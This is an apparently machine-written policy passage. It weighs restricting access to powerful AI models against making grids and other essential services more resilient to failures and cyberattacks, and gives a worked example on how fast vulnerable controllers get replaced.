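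The main weakness of limits is that they may not last. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because of concerns about misuse. Two graduate students released a similar model that August, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. Far fewer groups can afford to copy the strongest models today, so limits might now last longer. But a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) can't take back the copies.

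Limits also do nothing about dangers that don't depend on new AI. They would not have prevented the Iberian blackout or the Optus failure, and probably not the attacks on French freezers. They could even delay tools that defenders need to find flaws or public offices need to clear backlogs. A developer can give such tools to selected defenders first, but it is more likely to choose large banks than small water companies.

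Making essential services more resilient helps regardless of what causes a failure, and a country can improve its own grid without its rivals' cooperation. But the work is slow, and its benefits are hard to see in years when nothing goes wrong. Operators may also invest too little in it, because much of the harm from a blackout falls on other people.

Replacing vulnerable equipment and limiting hacking tools can each make the other more useful. Suppose utilities replace 10 percent of today's vulnerable controllers each year. If criminals get a powerful new hacking tool in two years, 80 percent of those controllers will still be in use. If limits delay the tool by another two years, 60 percent will be. If utilities replace none, the delay only postpones the same attack.

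Limiting AI and keeping institutions working compete for political attention. But a country in serious disorder could hardly enforce a limit on AI, so even people who consider limits the best protection have reason to keep institutions working.
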